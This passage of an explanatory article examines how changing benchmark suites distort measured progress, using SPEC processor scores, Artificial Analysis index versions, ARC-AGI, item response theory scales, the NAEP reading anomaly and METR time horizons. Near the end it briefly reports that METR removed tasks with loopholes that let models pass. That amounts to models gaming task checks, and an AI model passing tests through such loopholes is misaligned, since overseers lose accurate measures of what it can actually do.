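| Before 1986 | 25% | better chip technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | microprocessors and new designs |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | limits on power and on running instructions in parallel |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | limits on the use of several cores |
| Since 2015 | 9% | the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip |

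In *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth*, Ekman and Warg place the slowdown earlier. They found growth of more than 50% a year from 1985 to 1996, but 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. Over seven years, a processor becomes about 19 times as fast at the textbook's 52% a year, but 11 times as fast at 41%. Both accounts can be right, because the textbook's figure is an average over 17 years. Growth of about 60% a year for the first ten years and 41% for the next seven would still average 52%.

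Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a blog analysis, estimates growth separately for each suite's lifetime. It finds annual growth of 26.2% for the 1992 suite, 25.9% for the 1995 suite, 14.2% for the 2000 suite, 13.9% for the 2006 suite and 10.5% for the 2017 suite. The early figures are about half the textbook's, probably because the blog covers average desktop computers and the textbook's chart covers faster ones.

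Growth within a single suite depends much less on the conversions. If the slowdown had come only from bad joins, it should have disappeared when the blogger looked at each suite separately, but it didn't. The textbook's main breaks, in 2003, 2011 and 2015, also fall in years when SPEC didn't change suites, and the first has a physical explanation. Until around 2004, engineers could shrink transistors and make them faster without increasing the power used by each square millimetre of chip.

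### How errors build up at the joins

Wang and colleagues tested how well a single conversion factor predicts a machine's score on the next suite. It accounted for 78% of the variation in scores between the 1995 and 2000 suites, 70% between 2000 and 2006, and 83% between 2006 and 2017. They also tried a regression that used the old score and machine characteristics such as clock speed and number of cores. This raised the first two figures to 89% and 74% but lowered the third to 80%. They kept the single factor because it was much simpler.

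Those percentages describe errors for individual machines. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a trend, but an error in the conversion factor shifts the score of every machine on one side of the join. Going from the 1989 suite to the 2017 suite takes five joins. If each factor is typically wrong by 10%, the combined error is about 22% when the errors are independent and 61% when they all go the same way.

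Such errors hardly affect the long-run growth rate. Spread over 28 years, a 22% error changes estimated annual growth by less than one percentage point. The errors matter much more in comparisons of growth just before and just after a change of suite. If true growth is 9% a year, a 10% error at a join makes growth over the surrounding three years look like 12.5% or 5.6%. A sudden change in growth that coincides with a new suite therefore needs better evidence than one in the middle of a suite's life.

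Some errors, such as those from tuning, don't cancel even with thousands of machines. Suppose machines double in true speed during a suite's life, from 10 to 20, but tuning raises the later score to 25. On a new suite without the inflation, the later machine scores 20, so the factor for converting old scores to new ones is 0.8. This factor lowers the early machine's score from 10 to 8, although tuning never inflated that score. Measured growth is still 2.5 times, although true speed only doubled. A new suite can stop further inflation, but linking it to the old one this way preserves the inflation already in the trend.

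Another error arises because the machines with scores on both suites are mostly new. Programs in a new suite often need more memory, and an old machine with a small cache may run them especially slowly. Suppose machines sold during the overlap score half as much on the new suite as on the old one, but a nine-year-old machine would score only 40% as much. Halving the old machine's score to estimate its result on the new suite would overstate its speed by 25% and reduce measured growth over those nine years by about 2.5 percentage points a year.

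The best check on a trend that spans more than one suite is to run the same suite on machines from the beginning and end of the period. Henning (2021), in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, ran an old benchmark on a new chip. This avoids having to link scores from different suites, although the old programs may no longer resemble what people run.

### The Intelligence Index, version by version

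SPEC's 2017 suites lasted nine years. Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index four times in September 2026 alone. The table covers every version since February 2025:

| Version | Start | Added | Removed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February 2025 | no details given | no details given | |
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | IFBench; AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2024; MATH-500 (school competition mathematics) | new weights |
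| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) | | new weights |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks); τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | | new weights |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work); AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers); CritPt (research physics) | MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU); LiveCodeBench (programming); AIME 2025 | four categories, each with 25% |
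| 4.1 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1; τ³-Banking (customer support) | Terminal-Bench Hard; τ²-Bench Telecom; IFBench | agents' tasks rise to 34%, general tasks fall to 18% |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | | | new grading models |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase; GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | new weights |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA; Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking; Terminal-Bench 2.1 | |
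| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September 2026 | | | new judges, then a new way to calculate Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0; Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks); HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA; SciCode (scientific programming); AA-LCR; Humanity's Last Exam | four categories at 25% again; GDP.pdf falls from 10% to 5%; CritPt cut to 40 questions |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | | | CritPt regraded |

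Version 5 kept none of the tests from August 2025, although HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. Even between versions 4.3.2 and 5.0, only four tests continued unchanged. They make up 35% of the new weight, and new or revised tests make up the rest.

In September, Artificial Analysis explained that it had held back updates to keep its index stable while companies released major models, but that the best models were now improving too fast to wait for version 5. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and version 5 raised it to 60%. These are good reasons to update an index used for choosing a model today, but the frequent changes leave only short periods with a consistent scale for measuring progress. Alongside version 5, the company launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

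A blogger, datamager, tried to estimate how much the changes had moved scores by replaying four periods of the index from old leaderboards preserved by the Internet Archive. In this analysis, one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average, and by up to 50% for the worst-affected model. The post's wording, "30% points", could mean per cent or percentage points, but its example of a model falling from 69 to 35, a drop of about half, suggests per cent.

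This is one blogger's analysis, and the post doesn't include the code. But the size of the drop is plausible, since Claude Opus 5 also fell 30%, from 63 in August to 44 in late November, though over several versions.

In the same post, the blogger predicted when each test would saturate, judging that GPQA Diamond already had and expecting τ³-Banking and SciCode to remain useful beyond 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September, which is consistent with that judgment, but it also replaced τ³-Banking that month and removed SciCode in October. Either those two were closer to saturation than the blogger estimated, or the company had other reasons, such as wanting more private and realistic tests. An index can therefore lose tests well before they stop measuring progress.

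### The open-weight gap in version 5

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gap of 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, had not yet released the model's weights. The best models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, so the gap was 26 points if only models with released weights are counted.

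The published scores and weights show where most of the 12 points come from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

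The best score of any open-weight model on FrontierCode was 28%. The three tests new to the index account for at least 9.6 points of the gap. On the remaining tests, the two models' leads nearly cancel out. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in version 4.3 of the index.

The gap can widen this much without any change in the models, so someone who plotted the published gaps by date might conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen far behind even if they hadn't. Version 5 spreads scores out more than version 4.3 did, even for a single model. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart in version 4.3 and 29 points apart in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference grew from 10 points to 20.

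If the new suite stretched every gap by 1.5 to 2 times, a 3-point gap would become 4.5 to 6 points. The rest of the increase probably reflects the kinds of task that Artificial Analysis added. Open-weight models may be weaker at scientific research and difficult knowledge questions, which the old suite tested less, so version 4.3 would have understated a real weakness. They may also have benefited more from training on public tests, which would help them less in version 5 because it relies more on private ones. If so, version 4.3 overstated their ability even on the skills it tested. The total scores aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

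### The shorter physics test

CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. For version 5, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. Luck affects this selection much less than it affects choosing questions because models failed them, since all 35 attempts at a question had to succeed for it to be removed. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, all 35 would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

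Removing the easy questions lowers scores and widens the gaps between them. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 remaining questions and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models solved all 30 removed questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full test, a gap of about 15 points. For models that always solve the easy questions, any improvement raises the score 1.75 times as much on the short test as on the full one.

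The shorter test is better for comparing leading models, because the 30 easy questions it drops did not distinguish them, but it is worse for tracking progress over a long period. A model that could solve only those 30 questions would score 43% on the full test and zero on the short one. Keeping the easy questions for a separate historical series would avoid this problem.

### Separate versions

Another way to replace a test is to number each version and never combine their scores, as ARC-AGI does. Its first two versions consist of abstract puzzles, and the third uses interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out.

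Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the ARC-AGI test. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. The third version appeared in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

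Giving each version of a suite its own number prevents the apparent drop in scores that occurs when a harder test continues an old series. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, and no reader will think the model got worse, because the names show that the tests are different. The version numbers also make it clear which scores belong together, as long as readers check the set-up too, since the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 30 points depending on the set-up.

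Scores from the two versions alone can't show whether progress sped up. Scores rose by about 93 points in 18 months on the second version and by 78 points in eight months on the third. The rise on the third version was faster per month, but its tasks may lie closer together in difficulty. Scores on both versions also started at the flat bottom of the response curve, so a later surge was likely. Linking the versions would require models with informative scores on both. GPT-6.2 Astra is a poor choice because its score on the second version is so close to the maximum.

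### Rolling questions

Some benchmark makers replace questions continuously instead of launching a new version every few years. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each was published, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench similarly adds questions based on recent material across several subjects. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly.

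New questions reduce contamination, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Contest organisers write problems for human competitors and have no reason to keep them equally hard for AI models. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on last year's questions and this year's model scores 65% on new ones. On the response curve used earlier, this looks like a gain of about 0.2 units of ability. If the new questions are 0.2 units easier, almost all of that gain comes from the change in difficulty, and if they are 0.2 units harder, the true gain is about twice as large.

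Drift can also build up gradually, without the visible break that alerts readers to a sudden replacement. If questions become 0.1 units harder each year while models improve by 0.5 units, scores will rise by only 0.4 units a year.

A tester can measure how much the difficulty has changed by running last year's model on both years' questions. Neither set was in that model's training data, so a change in its score mostly reflects a change in difficulty. Testing this year's model on last year's questions is less reliable, because it may have seen those questions and answers during training. Testers therefore need access to old models. Outsiders can easily keep using a model whose weights are public, but they can't use a closed model once the company withdraws it.

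## Can AI benchmarks be joined on one continuous scale?

A conversion factor links two suites at a time, while item response theory can link dozens of tests at once, even if no system has taken all of them. The method estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

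For AI benchmarks, the usual version adds a slope to the response curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Each model has one ability value, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A computer starts with guesses for these numbers, works out the scores they imply, and adjusts the guesses until the implied scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works with whatever scores exist, as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

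In the following example, model B takes both an old benchmark and a new one, and two other models take only one each. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (year 1) | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B (year 2) | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C (year 3) | not tested | 50% | 3 |

Model A's score of 50% gives it an ability of 0, and model B's 88% gives it an ability of 2. Model B scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts its ability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its ability is also 3.

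If the new benchmark replaced the old one in year 3, the published scores for models A, B and C would be 50%, 88% and 50%, and model C would look no better than model A. Their estimated abilities are 0, 2 and 3. Model B's low score on the new benchmark raises the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty without changing the estimate of model B's ability.

The example assumes that the new benchmark's slope is known, but one shared model isn't enough to estimate it. If the slope were 2, the new benchmark's difficulty would be 2.5 and model C would be only half a unit ahead of model B. If the slope were 0.5, the lead would be two units. Testing model A, which is old and weak, on the new benchmark would help, but the estimate would be sensitive to its score. A score of 5% would imply a slope of about 1 and a lead of 1 unit. A score of 3%, just two fewer correct answers on a 100-question test,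 would imply a steeper slope and cut the lead to about 0.8 units.

Errors in slopes can also distort a trend. If analysts estimate the slopes of a whole generation of new tests at half their true value, progress will appear to double in speed when those tests replace the older ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent set-ups, and the rest came from outside sources. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

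Scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65.

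The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve but fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Its current version is Bayesian, so it calculates a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed. The other models' intervals show how uncertain their positions are relative to those two.

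Scores on two benchmarks can rise at very different speeds because their slopes differ. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

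Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling, away from the flat ends of the curve. It then uses all of that model's scores, including the extreme ones. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings because the method requires scores between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has retested it. Subtracting last year's published value for the best model from this year's would therefore mix progress with revisions to the scale. Taking both values from the same edition of the index avoids this.

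### What happens when benchmarks are removed?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how much the trend depended on particular benchmarks by re-estimating the growth rate 100 times, each time with some benchmarks randomly dropped. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

No single benchmark seems to be producing the trend. But the top of that range is about 1.5 times the bottom, a large difference for anyone trying to detect a change in speed. Random removal also tends to preserve the general character of the collection. If most of the benchmarks have answers that a computer can mark, so will most of the benchmarks in a typical random selection, and the selections will share any resulting bias. Detecting a shared bias requires splitting the benchmarks deliberately, as the paper does when it compares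 publicised benchmarks with others.

How developers group questions into benchmarks also affects the result. The method treats each benchmark as a single item, so dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Using the answers to individual questions would avoid this, but they are unavailable for many benchmarks, so the researchers used whole-benchmark scores in order to include more benchmarks.

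Another weakness is that the scale gives each model only one ability estimate. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, these estimates explained on average 71% of the variation in scores, but some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding programming tests to the collection would therefore raise the ability estimates of Claude models, and adding tests with images would raise those of Gemini models.

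*The Price of Intelligence* builds a similar scale from 4,605 scores and tests it more strictly. For five benchmarks with results for individual questions, it estimates models' ability from each benchmark alone and compares the resulting rankings with those from the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's place on the overall scale barely predicted how well it did at chess.

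The same study found that estimates were less certain for weaker models. The typical standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, mainly because leading models have been run on more tests. The start of a long trend is therefore usually less certain than its end.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The company describes the Progress Index as a scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. When the company introduces harder tests, the Progress Index should adjust for the lower scores they cause.

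The new index also uses item response theory. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, it draws on the company's own evaluations. Epoch AI also uses scores from independent leaderboards and, for some older benchmarks, from the models' developers. Relying on a single tester avoids selective reporting but makes the trend depend more on one company's choice of tests.

In these descriptions of the index, Artificial Analysis doesn't say which tests the index includes, what response curve it uses or what holds the scale fixed, so it is unclear whether adding a test can change the estimates for old models, as it can in Epoch AI's index. Without those details, outsiders can't reproduce the trend or check how sensitive it is to a single test.

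The charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, which is usually the one that uses the most computing power. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A rising line on the Progress Index can therefore reflect better models, more spending on each answer, or both. If a company added a higher effort setting to an existing model, the line could rise without any change in the model's weights. Artificial Analysis also charts the cost of reaching a given level on the index, which helps to separate model improvements from increased spending.

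### Anchoring on tests

Linking old and new models requires a fixed reference, such as a set of tests that both generations have taken. *The Price of Intelligence* uses ten such benchmarks. Each needed at least ten scores from before 1 July 2024 and ten from after it, and had to separate recent models reasonably well. The study first estimated the difficulties and slopes of these ten, then held those values fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale.

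However, a leaked test can distort every estimate linked through it. Suppose model B in the three-model example had trained on the old benchmark's answers and scored 88%, instead of the 73% expected from its true ability of 1. The analyst would estimate model B's ability as 2, and would then estimate both the new benchmark's difficulty and model C's ability as 3 instead of 2. Measured progress from model A to model C would be 50% too high, even though model C had never seen a leaked answer. Retiring the old benchmark afterwards would not correct the error.

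*The Price of Intelligence* looked for signs of contamination by checking whether models with the same estimated ability scored differently on an anchor test depending on their release year. Six of the nine anchors it could check this way showed such differences. Contamination could explain them, but so could other differences between models from different years, such as how developers trained them.

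The study then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect tests. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models changed. The study uses those distances to calculate how fast the price of a given level of capability has fallen. When it treated the ability estimates as exact, dropping the six tests changed the estimated fall in the price per token from 59% to 32% a year.

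The size of this effect depends on how uncertainty in the ability estimates is handled. With the method chosen in advance, the estimated price fall changed from 40% to 29% a year, a difference that could have been due to chance.

### Anchoring on models

The alternative is to keep a set of old models, run them on each new test and treat their abilities as known. The models' weights stay the same unless the developer updates them, and they can't have trained on questions written later, so their scores give a clean estimate of a new test's difficulty. Leaked test questions can still inflate the scores of later models.

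Old models eventually tell the analyst little because they score close to zero on the hardest new tests. The analyst then has to add newer models, and each addition introduces some error, as each join does in a long history of processor speeds. Selecting questions that the old models failed also makes the new test look harder than it is, which exaggerates the ability of later models that do well on it.

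If a company withdraws a closed model, analysts have only its saved answers to existing tests. Artificial Analysis has allowed for this risk in some of its tests. In τ²-Bench, where one model plays a customer and another provides support, it chose an open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, as the customer, partly so that the same version would stay available. It now fixes the ratings on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, by setting the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. For AA-Briefcase, however, it uses a closed model, GPT-5.5, as the reference, set at 1,000.

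Models that grade answers can also be retired. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders for two of its tests because Google was phasing out the Gemini models it had been using. If the new grader is stricter, the test's fixed difficulty is wrong and old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Regrading the old models' answers solves the problem if someone saved them.

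The software around a model can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for running programs in SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 seconds to 300 because some correct programs were too slow to finish within the old limit. For the new version of CritPt, a physics test, it also gave models a tool for running code. After such changes, the analyst has to decide whether to retest the old models.

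Suppose new software adds 0.5 units to any model's apparent ability. This year's model with the new software scores 1.5 units above last year's model with the old software, but would score only 1 unit above it if both used the new software. The 1.5-unit gap measures progress in complete systems, and the 1-unit gap measures progress in the models alone. Both are useful, but a trend that switches between them will show a false change in the speed of progress.

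### The NAEP reading anomaly

In the 1980s, American education officials learned how much small changes to a test can matter. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US students to track achievement over time. Its 1986 reading assessment showed large drops in scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in NAEP's 18-year history.

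Reading scores fell sharply at ages 9 and 17 within two years, but *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a slight improvement among 13-year-olds over the same period. It is hard to think of a change in schools that would produce this pattern.

NAEP had also redesigned the assessment. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists changes to the age eligibility rules, a switch from testing at three different times of year to testing everyone in the spring, and the inclusion of four subjects.

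A panel of experts concluded that changes in the test's design and administration, rather than a real decline in students' reading, had caused the drop in NAEP reading scores. Rothman reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988) that one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the declines were real. The majority suggested that the changes may have hurt poorer students in particular. If so, adding the same number of points to every student's score would not have corrected the results.

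According to Education Week (1990), officials delayed the results, and their 1988 report included no comparison with earlier years. They also arranged to test students during the 1988 assessment to check whether the 1986 results were genuine. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*.

The best way to settle such a question is to give the old and new versions of a test to comparable groups of students in the same year. Both groups have had the same schooling, so any difference in their average scores beyond chance must come from the test or how it was given.

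NAEP also keeps a separate long-term trend assessment beside its main assessment. The main one can follow changes in what schools teach, while the long-term one is meant to stay comparable with earlier decades. Even the long-term assessment needed updating in 2004, when NAEP changed it to match current testing practice and, for the first time, provided accommodations for students with disabilities and English learners. The official report chapter *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* compares the modified version with a bridge assessment, which links the new series to the old one.

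Suppose students in the bridge group average 220 and those who take the modified version in the same year average 217. If the next group averages 221 on the modified version, the real gain is 4 points, but without the bridge it would look like 1 point.

AI researchers can make a cleaner comparison than NAEP can. NAEP has to compare different groups of children, because a child may remember the questions and will be older the next time. A stored model can take both versions of a test on the same day without learning anything from the first. But an AI benchmark may saturate within a year or two, while an unchanged reading test can last for decades because students' average reading ability changes slowly.

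### How far apart are the models?

Test scores can show that one model is more able than another, but the size of the gap also depends on the response curve that the analyst assumes. This is true even with clean tests, stable grading and old models that anyone can rerun. The table below gives four models' abilities on two scales.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
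|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on scale 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | steady |
| Ability on scale 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 1.7, 4.7, 13 | speeding up |
| Expected score on one test | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 15, 23, 23 | |

Scale 1 uses the response curve from the start of this section, with a slope of 1, and the test has a difficulty of 2. Each ability on scale 2 is e raised to the power of the ability on scale 1, and the test's difficulty becomes 7.4 in the same way. The curve for scale 2 is

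score = ability/(ability + difficulty).

In year 2, for example, this gives 2.7/(2.7 + 7.4), or 27%. The two scales predict the same score for every model on every test, so no amount of test results could show which is right. The same conversion works for tests with other slopes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5, yet the researchers note that many people were less impressed by the second jump. They suggest that each step felt smaller because more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that the estimates for older models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but a scale that compressed differences between stronger models could also make the first jump larger than the second while keeping the same ranking.

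The researchers also tried a straight response curve that rises from 0% to 100% and is flat at both ends. It predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes as much improvement as going from 88% to 95% on the S-shaped curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line. Overlapping tests reduce the disagreement between the curves, because a model that scores 95% on one test may score 50% on a harder one, where both curves are steep. There may be few harder tests for the newest and strongest models.

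Defenders of such indices can reply that a simple curve, chosen in advance, is still testable because it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. An analyst who has committed to a curve also can't switch to another later to get a preferred trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports one such test, using METR's time horizons, which were not used to estimate the models' abilities. The researchers randomly chose about 60% of the models with known time horizons and fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They then used the line to predict the remaining models' time horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation. Scores on the science test GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but for only about ten models.

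This is good evidence that the combined scale captures something that individual benchmarks measure less well. But a random selection makes the test easier than predicting future models from past ones, because the analyst already knows the time horizons of some of the newest models.

The result doesn't settle the question of distance either, because the straight line relates ability to the logarithm of the time horizon. Under the paper's formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. The same progress therefore looks steady in units of ability but rapidly accelerating in hours, and the prediction is equally accurate in either unit.

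Forecasts can at least test a rule for extending the trend. On scale 1, another year of steady growth would take ability from 3 to 4 and the expected score from 73% to 88%. On scale 2, repeating the latest gain of 13 would take ability from 20 to 33 and the expected score to only 82%. If the next model scores 88%, steady growth on scale 1 will have given the better forecast. That would be a good reason to use scale 1 for forecasting, but it would not show that the model's latest improvement was the same size as the one before, because someone using scale 2 could have made the same forecast by multiplying ability by 2.7.

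## Do different suites give different growth rates for the same systems?

The most direct test is to measure the same systems with two suites and compare the growth rates. METR did something close to this in January 2026, when it changed the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. A task typically has about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite, METR lacked valid times and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

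Each model then tries each task several times, usually eight, and a scoring program passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (log h − log t))),

where t is the length of the task and h is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

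This is the usual response curve, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for the task, rather than estimating it from the models' results.

METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. It then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

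An error that scales all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed, which pushes their times towards the fastest a person could manage. If every recorded time is half what a typical professional would need, every horizon is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still right. An error that varies with task length does change the doubling time, because old models' horizons depend on short tasks and new models' on long ones.

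Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. When they calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified instead, they found a similar exponential trend with a shorter doubling time. They suspected that the difference came from that benchmark's estimates of task length. If those estimates are too short only for the easy tasks, older models' horizons are underestimated and growth looks too fast.

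### METR's change of suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task definition for 27, the human completion time for 13 and both for 13. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let models pass. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped METR measure the best models.

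The doubling times on the two suites, with 95% intervals where METR gives them, were:

| Models in the trend | Suite 1 | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on suite 1.1 than on suite 1, which is roughly how much shorter the doubling time is. Measured in doublings per year, growth is 26% faster, at 2.8 instead of 2.2. At these rates, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold in a year on suite 1 and 6.9-fold on suite 1.1.

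The figure for 2019 to 2025 stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the suites agree. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both trend lines use the estimates from the old suite for those three models. These are the earliest points on the line, where each point has the most influence on the slope. The new line also fits the data slightly less well.

The results for individual models show why the more recent trend became steeper:

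| Model | Horizon on suite 1, minutes | Horizon on suite 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
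| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

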